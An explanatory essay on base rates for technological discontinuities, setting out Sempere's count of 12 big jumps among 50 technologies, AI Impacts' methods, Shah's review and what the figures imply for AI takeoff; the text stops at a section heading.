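# Nuño Sempere's prior for technological discontinuities and the base rate for AI takeoff

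## What a technological discontinuity is, and why AI Impacts thought large ones rare

In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (October 2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere asked how often technologies make a sudden, large jump in progress, hoping to find a starting figure for forecasts about artificial intelligence. He looked at 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 12 of them (24%) had seen a "big" jump. He concluded that such jumps are not uncommon, whereas AI Impacts, a research group that had studied the question since 2015, thought large ones were rare.

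In this debate, a discontinuity is a sudden advance far above the past trend. AI Impacts measures its size in years of progress at the previous rate, so a ten-year discontinuity is an advance that would have taken ten years at that rate. Other fields use the word more loosely. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) collects several definitions from management research, including one that covers any innovation that could improve performance five to ten times over existing products. It also notes that long-run studies of performance mostly find steady exponential improvement, without clear evidence of dramatic jumps.

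A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which something happened. The cases a forecaster counts are the reference class, and choosing a different class can give a very different rate. A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering evidence specific to the case. Someone who knew only that AI is a technology might start from Sempere's 24%, then raise or lower that estimate after learning how AI research works.

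### Discontinuities and fast takeoffs

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI, which can do about everything a person can do intellectually, to AI far beyond that level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs only by how long they last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises his categories as slow (decades to centuries), moderate (months to years) and fast (minutes to days).

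A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity. If some measure of AI capability doubles every month, it grows about four-thousandfold in a year, yet each month's value is what the earlier trend predicts. The growth rate can also increase over time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a standard equation for AI that helps to improve AI, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability, t is time, k is a constant and r sets how strongly current capability contributes to further gains. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, and capability approaches infinity at a finite date. Ord expects something to halt any real process before that date, but until then capability still passes through every intermediate level.

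The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which maps disagreements about AI risk, keeps the two ideas apart in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*. An intelligence explosion, in its terms, is AI accelerating the improvement of AI until progress is almost vertical over a large range. A discontinuity is a very large, very sudden jump around the arrival of human-level AI that owes nothing to this feedback. It could happen if, say, a nearly complete system were useless until researchers found the last missing part. The project gives its own reading of three public positions and adds a sceptic's:

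| | Intelligence explosion | Discontinuity around human-level AI | Economic growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant doublings on the way |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | No | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete doublings of about a year on the way |
| Robin Hanson | No | No | Doubling in weeks to months |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubling in years or longer |

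Yudkowsky, who has long argued that takeoff will be abrupt, expects both an intelligence explosion and a discontinuity. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects only the explosion. Hanson, an economist, expects neither, but still expects an economy that doubles within months. A low base rate for discontinuities therefore counts against one part of Yudkowsky's view but barely affects Christiano's, although Christiano also forecasts very rapid change.

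Google DeepMind's safety planning relies on a related distinction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to computing power, research effort and data, but it does not assume the same relative to calendar time. According to the paper, there is a significant chance of a large jump in calendar time if AI systems take over AI research, because research effort would have risen sharply.

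Jumps can also happen without a takeoff. Egyptian builders raised the record height for a structure from about 13 metres to 146.5 metres in roughly a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected around ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities through a Facebook question, a Quora question, personal contacts and a cash bounty. They also searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for metrics with usable historical data, such as the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day for Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each later data point, a researcher decided what the trend had been until then, normally a straight line or an exponential curve, and compared the new point with it.

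AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, explains the calculation with made-up numbers. A metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. Now a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and since five years have really gone by, the discontinuity is 95 years:

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95

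Because the method subtracts the elapsed time, it records no discontinuity if a field stands still for a century and then makes all the progress it should have made in that century.

AI Impacts counts a jump of at least ten years as substantial and one of at least 100 years as large. A researcher also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it. AI Impacts calls jumps that passed this test robust. Of the 39 large discontinuities in the collection, only 14 were robust.

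By April 2020 the group had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends contained a jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained a jump of more than 100 years. Twelve, or 32%, contained a large and robust discontinuity. These discontinuities came from ten events, since one event can affect several trends. The events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

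Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. The bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had around 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if the trend is exponential, and more than 3,000 if it is linear or leaves out early gunpowder. Making one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, and TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The cost data are thin, but they give no sign that the bomb made explosions cheaper, let alone discontinuously cheaper.

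By contrast, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump of ten years' progress or more in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The ratings come from a Swedish list that tests chess software on standard hardware. The largest jump, of four years, came in 2008, when a strong new program and faster test machines arrived together. The period includes 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, so in this series, at least, machines surpassed the best humans without a break in the trend.

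The 32% figure is consistent with large discontinuities being rare, because many of the trends run for centuries and the jumps are spread thinly along them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by Katja Grace, one of the project's main authors, found an average of 0.001 large and robust discontinuities per trend per year. About 1.4% of new data points produced one. Still, these discontinuities accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress.

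The 32% is also, in AI Impacts' view, at best an upper bound for technological trends in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. An AI Impacts researcher described the filtering in a comment on Sempere's post. The group collected data on a technology only after someone had suggested it as possibly discontinuous and brief research had made it look worth pursuing. The 32% is the share of these promising cases that contained a large and robust jump. If only one technology in ten were promising in this sense, and the other nine never jumped, the general rate would be about 3%. Nobody at AI Impacts had measured what proportion of technologies were promising. The 32% could also be too low, because the group studied certain trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

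### The default chance for human-level AI

AI Impacts argued for a low default before most of these numbers existed. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) starts from what one should expect without specific knowledge of human-level AI, and describes the base rate for large discontinuities as "extremely low". AI Impacts based this on about five verified jumps of more than ten years and several other likely ones. The page still gave the figure as five after its last revision in May 2020, although the group had by then counted 63 events, 15 of them robust. Grace had also shifted a little by then, writing that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding convincing cases as considerable evidence that they were rare, but the researchers later received better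 suggestions and found jumps where they had not been looking for them.

The low default deliberately excludes jumps from zero. When a capability first appears, its metric goes from zero to a positive number, which on AI Impacts' measure is infinitely many years of progress at once. For example, the number of scooters of a given brand jumps this way on the first day of production. Every metric that starts at zero has such a jump, so AI Impacts considers them common and mostly uninteresting.

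The exclusion may matter for AI, because human-level AI might be the first of its kind and might arrive already powerful in some important way. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability would show up in some broader metric that already had a history. For example, an AI with a new trait that could transform the economy would also improve the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have long measured. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on researchers having checked the right broad metrics, and AI Impacts concedes that it may have failed to look at them properly.

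The page then considers reasons to think AI unusual. One is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, so that a single insight would deliver most of it. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things and discontinuities have stayed rare. Another is that a finished system could be copied across millions of computers, which might cause a discontinuity. AI Impacts answers that all software can be copied this way, and that a new program normally replaces one only slightly worse. In both cases, AI Impacts reasons that the feature is common and discontinuities are rare, so the feature does not usually cause them. Both answers therefore depend on the base rate of discontinuities, and a higher rate would weaken them.

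AI Impacts gives a more independent answer to the argument from thresholds. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, until the cost offset much of the gain. AI Impacts infers that speed might jump while value for money did not, and cites nuclear weapons as an example. It is more guarded about an intelligence explosion. It accepts that the process would look much like a discontinuity to people living through it, even if each step were only a little faster than the last. Its main objection is that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate.

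Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adopts the conclusion that the base rate is low and adds a mechanism to explain it. When thousands of people work to improve one thing, the work splits into many smaller problems. A breakthrough on one of them either leaves the others as bottlenecks or adds only a small part of the total improvement. The paper allows that a large enough paradigm shift could invalidate this reasoning.

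### The Great Eastern and the choice of measure

All these counts depend on how one measures a jump, and one of the ten events shows how much. The Great Eastern, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's iron steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in those warships by cargo tonnage and 407 years ahead by weight.

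The warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola than an exponential, though, and that hyperbola reached unlimited size in about 1869. On that curve, no ship in 1858 could be more than about a decade ahead of the trend, so the Great Eastern's lead shrinks from 400 years to 11 or 13. AI Impacts kept the larger figure because it assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow some other curve. There is a case for this rule, since ships of unlimited size did not appear in 1869. But the rule also means that if AI progress followed Ord's hyperbola, an analyst who extrapolated exponentially could find a series of discontinuities where one who had fitted the hyperbola would find none.

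Before his 2020 study, Sempere had reached a third figure for the Great Eastern. His *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* counts the ship as a discontinuity of 41 years, because no ship surpassed its length until 1899. This figure measures how long rivals took to catch up, whereas AI Impacts measures how long progress at the earlier pace would have taken to reach the same point. Sempere's figure also varies with the feature chosen. It is 43 years for gross tonnage and 55 for passenger capacity.

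His other main case was the time needed to travel around the Earth. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, the first human spaceflight, was one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if each halving of the time counts equally. With a threshold of ten years, it is a discontinuity only on the second measure.

Sempere was wary of drawing a base rate from such material. He wrote that the Great Eastern had come to his attention because it was surprising, and that going through Wikipedia's lists of the branches of engineering and science might be better.

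## How Sempere counted 12 big discontinuities in 50 technologies

For his 2020 study, Sempere followed his own advice and started from a list of technologies. AI Impacts had searched for discontinuities, as had Sempere in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, but a collection of discontinuities can't show how common they are because it leaves out the technologies that never had one. Wikipedia's list of articles on the history of technology includes technologies with and without discontinuities. Its editors probably weren't thinking about discontinuities when they compiled it, so Sempere treated 50 of its entries as a roughly random sample and checked what share had one.

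Sempere read about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether progress had jumped. He accepted that this was less rigorous than measuring it. AI Impacts could only study trends with usable data, whereas he wanted a prior for all discontinuities, including those that nobody had recorded in figures.

Sempere admitted that his sample may be biased, because Wikipedia's editors may write about whatever comes easily to mind and may favour the English-speaking world, but he thought it was good enough. He worried more about his own bias, since a person interested in discontinuities will probably see too many of them. He suggested that pooling many people's judgements would dilute that bias, but he made the published count alone.

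The list may also over-represent jumps, even if no editor intended it, because an invention that suddenly transforms a field is more likely to get its own history article. The list includes the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for copying DNA, which Sempere says "*is* the discontinuity". A laboratory method that had improved in small steps might have got only a paragraph in a longer article. A few entries instead lower the share of big jumps. Perpetual motion machines cannot improve at all, and Sempere thought nanotechnology had not really started. Without those two, the share would be 12 in 48, or 25%.

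### The coding

Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, a revision of his public database, recorded whether each technology had plausibly seen a discontinuity and, if so, how large it was. The two judgements combine as follows:

| Was there a discontinuity? | Big | Medium | Small | No size given | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Maybe | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
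| Probably not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 11 | 18 | 50 |

The 12 technologies with big discontinuities are aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor and PCR. The transistor is the only one Sempere marked "maybe". Without it, the share of the 50 technologies with big discontinuities falls from 24% to 22%.

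Sempere had no fixed scale for the size of a discontinuity. In 1905 a new machine let a crew of two make 17,280 glass bottles in 24 hours, whereas six men and boys had made 2,880 in a day. The cost of a gross of bottles fell from $1.80 to 10 or 12 cents, at least a fifteenfold drop. Sempere called this jump medium, but he called the one in automobiles big because of the speed of Henry Ford's production, for which he gave no figure. Presumably he weighed a technology's importance as well as how suddenly it progressed. He did not compare each gain with the earlier rate of improvement, as AI Impacts would have done.

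Sempere described chromatography and bladed weapons as "pretty unknown to me", and said that his sense of how good oscilloscopes were at a given date felt "particularly thin". His labels also differ between two tables in the revision of 15 October 2020. The main table lists the transistor as big and the diesel car as medium, while a second table, added at the same time, reverses them. Both tables have twelve big discontinuities in total. The difference may be a slip or a change of mind, but either way these two cases were close to the boundary between medium and big.

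### What caused the jumps

Sempere collected explanations of how jumps happen as he went along. Some jumps came from unusually methodical inventors. The Wright brothers' first glider, in 1900, had about half the lift they expected, and their second did worse. They built a wind tunnel, tested 200 wing designs and corrected earlier errors about lift and drag. In 1902 they flew a third glider hundreds of times. Sempere dated the discontinuity in aviation to that year, before the first powered flight.

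War and state money produced other jumps. Several countries developed radar quickly and in relative secrecy during the Second World War, and Sempere estimated that Germany's missile programme cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He also credited simple physical and chemical tricks. De Laval nozzles, which speed up exhaust gas by narrowing and then widening its path, raised the efficiency of rockets from 2% to 64%. The Bayer and Hall–Héroult processes made aluminium cheap. Industrialisation also made glass, candles and paper cheaper, although Sempere rated none of those jumps as big.

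A large physical advantage may not be enough to make progress sudden. Richard Korzekwa, director at AI Impacts, compares the atomic bomb with the laser. He considers the laser's basic physical advantage over other light sources at least as great as the bomb's over conventional explosives, yet the first lasers were not very useful. They were cheap to build and improve, so nobody needed the first one to work well. On this account, the bomb's progress was sudden partly because each attempt was expensive. The Hiroshima bomb used perhaps a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so its designers had a strong reason to avoid the usual series of poor prototypes.

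### From 24% to 8%

Sempere's "big" is a looser label than AI Impacts' "large and robust", so he assumed, based on AI Impacts' 32%, that about a third of his twelve big discontinuities would count as "large and robust". That gives four technologies in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to "~10%".

The AI Impacts researcher who commented on the post thought this reasonable, though perhaps too high, and set out why the two percentages could be combined. The 32% applies only to the cases that AI Impacts had already picked out as promising. In the researcher's view, Sempere had roughly estimated the missing figure, the share of all technologies that would get that far. Multiplying the two gives the share of all technologies with a large and robust jump:

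0.24 × 0.32 ≈ 0.077, or about 4 in 50

The result depends on whether Sempere's big cases correspond to AI Impacts' promising ones. AI Impacts had also investigated a technology that Sempere rated as only medium. If all his medium cases counted as promising too, the share would be 21 in 50 and the final figure about 13%.

Eight of Sempere's 50 technologies overlapped with AI Impacts' own cases, which allowed a rough check. Sempere had rated seven of them big and the eighth "maybe" and medium. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. The researcher left out the "maybe" and put the rate at 42%, or three in seven. Sempere answered that eight cases are very few. If the true rate were 32%, the chance of exactly two confirmed cases out of eight would be 28%, and the chance of exactly three would be 27%:

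28 × 0.32² × 0.68⁶ ≈ 0.28

56 × 0.32³ × 0.68⁵ ≈ 0.27

So three confirmed cases fit his assumption of one third, but they would fit many other rates almost as well. They are also weaker evidence than they seem, because AI Impacts needed to find only one jump in a field. AI Impacts and Sempere can therefore agree that a field was discontinuous while pointing to different events. For example, AI Impacts' ten large and robust events include the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the intercontinental ballistic missile, but Sempere dates the first big jumps in aviation and rockets to 1902 and 1888.

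People judging discontinuities can also mistake importance for suddenness. Korzekwa notes that penicillin and the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser, did not count as discontinuities under AI Impacts' narrow definition. Many people classifying technologies from memory would probably have called both big discontinuities.

### Printing and the "robust" test

Sempere suspected that the word "robust" was "doing too much work". A real jump can fail AI Impacts' test because the data are poor. For example, he was astonished that AI Impacts had not counted the fall in book prices after Johannes Gutenberg introduced the printing press to Europe.

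AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* (2020) explains why. The English price series has only 32 quotations from before 1450, and they vary widely with the size and quality of the manuscript. Prices had already dropped around 1350, which one economist attributes to the spread of paper-making. The press is clearly a discontinuity on a wide range of assumptions when measured against prices after that drop, but if the trend starts earlier, the lower prices of printed books could be a continuation of a decline that paper had begun.

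The researchers found jumps in the number of books produced, of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550. But they had only one figure per century before 1500 and one per half-century afterwards, and the same series has a jump of 161 years in 900, long before the press. With data this sparse, a jump of a century may not reflect a sudden change in any particular year. Sempere is right that the researchers excluded printing because of poor data, but better data could have either confirmed a discontinuity or ruled one out.

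His explanation of the jump held up less well. He had written that the Chinese invented printing but applied it to a script with far too many characters, so it became much more efficient when Europeans used it for the Latin alphabet. A commenter objected that Chinese and European printers almost certainly had no contact. The commenter added that Gutenberg's main innovation, casting large quantities of metal type from a mould, had no Chinese precedent, and that Europe already had cheap paper from water-powered mills. Sempere replied that the commenter was probably right and that he had not looked into it much. *Two Kinds of Technology Change* also stresses paper. According to the essay, movable type existed in China by 1050, while books before the fourteenth century were mostly on sheepskin parchment. If paper explains part of the jump, the press accounts for less of it.

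### Broad fields and narrow ones

The AI Impacts researcher also thought 8% was too high because some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, are broad fields containing many technologies, while others, such as condoms, are narrow. A broad field will probably contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. For example, if each technology had a 3% chance of a discontinuity, a field of ten independent technologies would have a 26% chance of at least one. The researcher added that AI may be one of these broad fields, in which case the higher rate would apply to it, but many jumps within it would not matter for safety. A sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer would be less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

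Sempere replied that breadth could also work the other way. A broad field may attract more talent and money, but each advance inside it moves the whole field less, and it is easier to improve candle-making by 1% than aviation. He then sorted his 50 technologies by breadth:

| Size of discontinuity | 21 broad fields | 29 narrower ones |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 5 (24%) | 7 (24%) |
| Medium | 6 (29%) | 3 (10%) |
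| Small | 3 (14%) | 8 (28%) |
| None | 7 (33%) | 11 (38%) |

Big jumps were equally common in broad and narrow fields. Medium ones were more common in broad fields, which Sempere took as some support for the researcher's idea. The equal rates of big jumps are weak evidence, because they depend on how he sorted a few cases. He asked whether a technology had more than one broad subcategory and otherwise went by intuition. He counted aluminium as broad and the automobile, radio and rockets as narrow. If those three counted as broad, big jumps would appear in 33% of broad fields and 15% of narrow ones.

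### The twelve cases under review

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, later went through all twelve big discontinuities. He thought 24% was a "pretty reasonable" estimate of the chance that a field has a big discontinuity at some point in its history, but he doubted several of the examples. He warned that he knew little about most of these fields and had not read most of the Wikipedia articles on them.

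Shah expects smooth progress where many people are already trying to improve something, because they will have found the easy gains. A jump in something that few people were working on therefore does not surprise him, and he does not think it says much about AI. His verdicts reflect this standard as well as the history:

| Technology | The jump Sempere saw | Shah's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Gutenberg's press | A discontinuity, partly because few people were working on it |
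| Rockets | Spinning rockets, de Laval nozzles, perhaps the German V-2 | Sounds like a relevant discontinuity, but he wanted numbers |
| Aluminium | Cheap refining | Probably a relevant discontinuity |
| Nuclear weapons | The atomic and hydrogen bombs | A zero-to-one jump with a huge impact |
| Spaceflight | The start of the space race | A zero-to-one jump |
| Aviation | The Wright brothers | A zero-to-one jump with little impact at first |
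| PCR | The technique itself | Probably a zero-to-one jump, or close to one |
| Petroleum | Rapid growth from about 1850 | Normal when a better product replaces a worse one |
| Automobile | The speed of Ford's production | Unsurprising, since few people had tried to improve it |
| Radar | Wartime development | More effort brought more progress, as the continuous view predicts |
| Radio | Marconi's work, then cheap transistor sets | Very fast progress from frequent innovations |
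| Transistor | The MOSFET, the type used in integrated circuits | Not a discontinuity |

Shah argued that petroleum should be judged by whether people's ability to heat their homes and travel long distances jumped, rather than by the quantity of oil burned, because those were the things people wanted. For printing, he used AI Impacts' data, although AI Impacts had not counted the press among its large and robust events. Europe was producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year with about 25,000 person-years of labour, and he presumed that very little of that labour went into finding better methods.

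Sempere had already defended radar against a commenter who argued that enough digging in archives can make any development look continuous. He agreed that wartime radar went through several versions, each better than the last, but thought the pace was fast enough to count as a discontinuity. Radar also made German submarines much less effective. Shah could accept this and still call radar continuous, because he would attribute the pace to the extra effort. On radio, AI Impacts found that its measures of telecommunications performance probably contained no discontinuities.

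The transistor is the weakest of the twelve. The MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than the older bipolar transistor. Sempere conceded the slow start but pointed to miniaturisation, where the MOSFET eventually proved much better. Manufacturers took decades to realise that advantage, though, so it is hard to call sudden, and Sempere himself had marked the case "maybe". Another commenter cited the economist William Nordhaus's data on computing costs, in which computations per dollar improved at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

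One commenter's objection would raise the count of big discontinuities. Sempere rated cryptography as medium because of the one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break if its users follow the rules. The commenter proposed Diffie–Hellman key exchange instead, a method published in 1976 that lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a monitored line. Before then, it was unclear whether this was even possible. A second commenter complicated the case by noting that British intelligence had secretly made the discovery earlier and that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had already devised a weaker scheme.

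The number of cases that remain after Shah's review depends on how one treats zero-to-one jumps. On his strictest reading, only printing, rockets and aluminium remain, which is 6% of the 50. Adding nuclear weapons and spaceflight makes five (10%), and adding aviation and PCR makes seven (14%). AI Impacts excludes jumps from zero. That rule would remove spaceflight, aviation and PCR if they were purely first appearances, but it would keep nuclear weapons, because explosives had a long earlier trend. Four technologies would then remain, which matches Sempere's 4 in 50.

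The match is partly luck. Sempere never said which four he had in mind, and AI Impacts' ten events include neither printing nor aluminium. Still, Shah's review and the AI Impacts calculation both lower the figure to about a tenth, for different reasons.

### How uncertain the count is

Even with perfect coding, 50 cases would leave a wide margin. For a share p in a sample of n cases, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

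(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

With 12 cases in 50, the interval runs from about 14% to 37%. With 4 in 50, it runs from about 3% to 19%.

These intervals reflect only sampling error. They assume that the 50 technologies are independent random picks from all technologies and that every label is correct. Sempere's cases are not fully independent. He dated the first big jump in radio to 1957, when transistors were replacing vacuum tubes and making sets much cheaper, and he dated the transistor's jump to the same year. One development may therefore account for two of the twelve big discontinuities.

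The choice of label matters even more. The share is 6% if only Shah's three strictest cases count. It rises to 38% if every technology Sempere marked "yes" counts, whatever the size of the jump, and to 64% if the "maybes" count too. Sempere argued that 12 in 50 would be a lower bound if he had been explaining away real jumps, but he admitted to a bias toward seeing too many.

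## From a count of technologies to a probability for AI

A forecast about AI also needs to include when a discontinuity might occur, which the 24% and 8% figures don't indicate. Sempere therefore estimated the chance per year of a discontinuity, given that none has occurred yet.

### Waiting times

Sempere measured the wait from the first mention of each technology to its first big discontinuity. The twelve waits range from 13 years for PCR to 3,850 years for petroleum, which he dated from its ancient use as asphalt. They average 1,055 years. If the yearly rate of big discontinuities is constant, it is one divided by the average wait, or about 0.1% a year.

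Sempere noted that AI Impacts also got 0.001 per year, but the match is a coincidence. As Grace explains, AI Impacts divided the number of discontinuities in each trend by the years it covered, then averaged across all trends, including those with no discontinuities. Sempere averaged only across technologies that had a discontinuity, and counted only the years before it.

He thought 1,055 years was too long a wait to apply to modern technology. Printing jumped in 1450 and nothing else on his list did so until petroleum in 1850, which suggested that discontinuities had once been much less common. So he dropped printing and started the clock in 1750, his date for the start of the Industrial Revolution, or at the technology's own beginning if that came later. The eleven remaining waits, in years, are:

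13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152, 163

They average 88 years, or 1.1% a year, which Sempere rounded to 1%.

The tenfold increase in the rate comes almost entirely from choosing 1750 as the cut-off. Six of the eleven technologies began after that date, so the cut-off does not affect their waits, which average 47 years. The other five are older, so their waits are counted from 1750 to the jump. Aviation's wait falls from 2,532 years to 152. Without a cut-off, the eleven waits would average 928 years.

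Some evidence supports measuring the rate from a later start date. Most of the discontinuities that AI Impacts found came after 1800, although Grace warns that better records could explain this. But the rate does not look constant in modern times either. Ten of Sempere's eleven jumps fall between 1850 and 1957, and the other, PCR, came in 1984. Seven of the nine robust events that AI Impacts dated after 1900 had happened by 1960. Sempere recognized that a constant rate might also be wrong because there could be a minimum wait after an invention, or because the rate could differ between the inventor's own generation and later ones.

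### Technologies that never jumped

The 88-year average also leaves out the 38 technologies without a big discontinuity. A technology whose first big jump will come in 2100 counts as having none, so the average omits long waits and is too short.

Sempere partly allowed for this. He applied the 1% only to technologies that have a discontinuity at some point, and multiplied it by his 10% chance that a technology has a large and robust one. That gave about 0.1% a year for a technology we know nothing else about.

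A more usual method is to divide the number of events by all the years in which one could have happened. Suppose that the 38 technologies without a big jump have existed for an average of 200 years each since 1750. The eleven that jumped add the 969 years they spent waiting:

11 / (969 + 38 × 200) = 11 / 8,569 ≈ 0.13% a year

The assumed 200 years is close to what Sempere's data imply. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, recorded a starting year for 44 of the 50 technologies, and other dates or general knowledge can fill the gaps. Counted up to 2020, the 38 technologies have about 8,560 years between them, or 225 each, which lowers the rate to 0.12%. The result still depends on the cut-off, though less than Sempere's average does for dates near 1750:

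| Clock starts no earlier than | Average of the eleven waits | Rate from that average | Jumps divided by all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 111 years | 0.9% | 0.10% |
| 1750 | 88 years | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| 1800 | 65 years | 1.5% | 0.14% |
| No cut-off | 928 years | 0.1% | Under 0.02% |

The last figure is so low because Sempere dates ceramics and furniture to around 30,000 BC, and those two alone add about 63,000 years without a big jump.

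The 0.12% covers all eleven big discontinuities, whereas Sempere's 0.1% covers only large and robust ones, so the similarity of the two figures does not confirm his. If a third of the eleven are large and robust, the comparable rate is about 0.04%. Part of the difference arises because his 0.1% is for a new technology, while the 0.04% is an average over new and old ones. In his model, most technologies never have a discontinuity, so the longer a technology goes without one, the less likely it is to have one later.

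### Sempere's estimate for AI

For AI, Sempere raised both numbers. He put the chance of a large and robust discontinuity at about 30%, and the yearly rate, if there is to be one, at perhaps 2%. He said he had not done this "in a principled way" but had drawn on his experience as a forecaster, and he thought that more reflection might change the estimate substantially. He also said the numbers might apply only while humans do the research, and so not to an intelligence explosion.

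The two numbers together give the chance of a jump within n years:

0.30 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

This comes to 3.4% within six years, which runs to October 2026, and 14% within thirty. The unadjusted prior of 10% at 1% a year would give 0.6% and 2.6% for the same periods. Even on the raised estimate, more than half of the 30% falls after 2050. A forecast like this is also very hard to test, because six years without a jump would lower the 30% only to about 27.5%.

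The only evidence Sempere offered for a higher probability was that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was "maybe a discontinuity". A commenter disagreed, arguing that OpenAI had seen language models improve predictably with scale and had built a larger one, which improved as predicted. Sempere replied that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), ten times as many as Microsoft's largest model of four months earlier. But the record parameter count had already grown about elevenfold in the previous year, from 1.5 billion to 17 billion, so GPT-3 was roughly eight months ahead of the trend, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

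The same commenter also considered whether a sudden burst of spending could produce a larger discontinuity. The commenter estimated that a secret five-year American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have cost about $1 trillion, compared with about $100 million for the largest AI projects of 2020. That ten-thousandfold difference was equivalent to slightly under four years of growth in the computing power used in AI, at the rate it was then growing.

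Another commenter thought this framing made jumps look too difficult. A model might be unremarkable at predicting text and still be a discontinuity in reasoning or writing code, and a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. This is a fair objection to relying on one metric, although the commenter agreed that GPT-3 was probably not a discontinuity in any strategically important ability.

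AI Impacts accepts the form of Sempere's argument. It wrote, when discussing AlphaZero, a program that learned several board games with one method, that a substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress would make a discontinuity near human-level AI more likely, provided that people had already been working on the metric. AI Impacts had not investigated AlphaZero, but it had examined AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012. Grace reports that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess ratings also rose smoothly, so there is little direct evidence for tripling the prior.

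### The 24% and the 5%

In September 2021 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Shah and several others discussed by text whether AI progress would be gradual. When the transcript appeared, Sempere commented that his base rate for big discontinuities was "just much higher" than the 5% that kept coming up, and pasted his whole table.

Nobody in the discussion had counted anything to get 5%. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, first used it as an example of a probability he would find too low. Shah then attached it to a base rate, in reply to a thought experiment of Bensinger's in which someone in 1800 learns that new physics will one day make city-destroying bombs possible and has to estimate the chance that the first one also destroys the Earth. Shah asked the others to suppose that, among past technologies, "1 technology out of 20" had made a sudden jump in something people care about. The person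 in 1800 should then start at about 5% and adjust on learning how the bomb works. Shah said he also started from about 5% for AI and saw no particular detail that should move him far.

Sempere was therefore right that his count was better supported than the 5%. But his 24% is the chance that a field has a big jump at any time in its history, whereas the debate was about a jump at one point, when AI first reaches roughly human level. His comment did not mention the yearly rates he had worked out a year earlier. Using his own figures of 30% and 2%, the chance of a jump is 2.9% over the next five years and reaches 5% only over nine years.

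### Shah's four reasons for a lower number

Shah accepted the 24% but gave four reasons for assigning AI a much lower probability. He wrote that these reasons together would bring his estimate "way lower than 5%" if he set aside the chance that he was wrong and the general difficulty of predicting the future.

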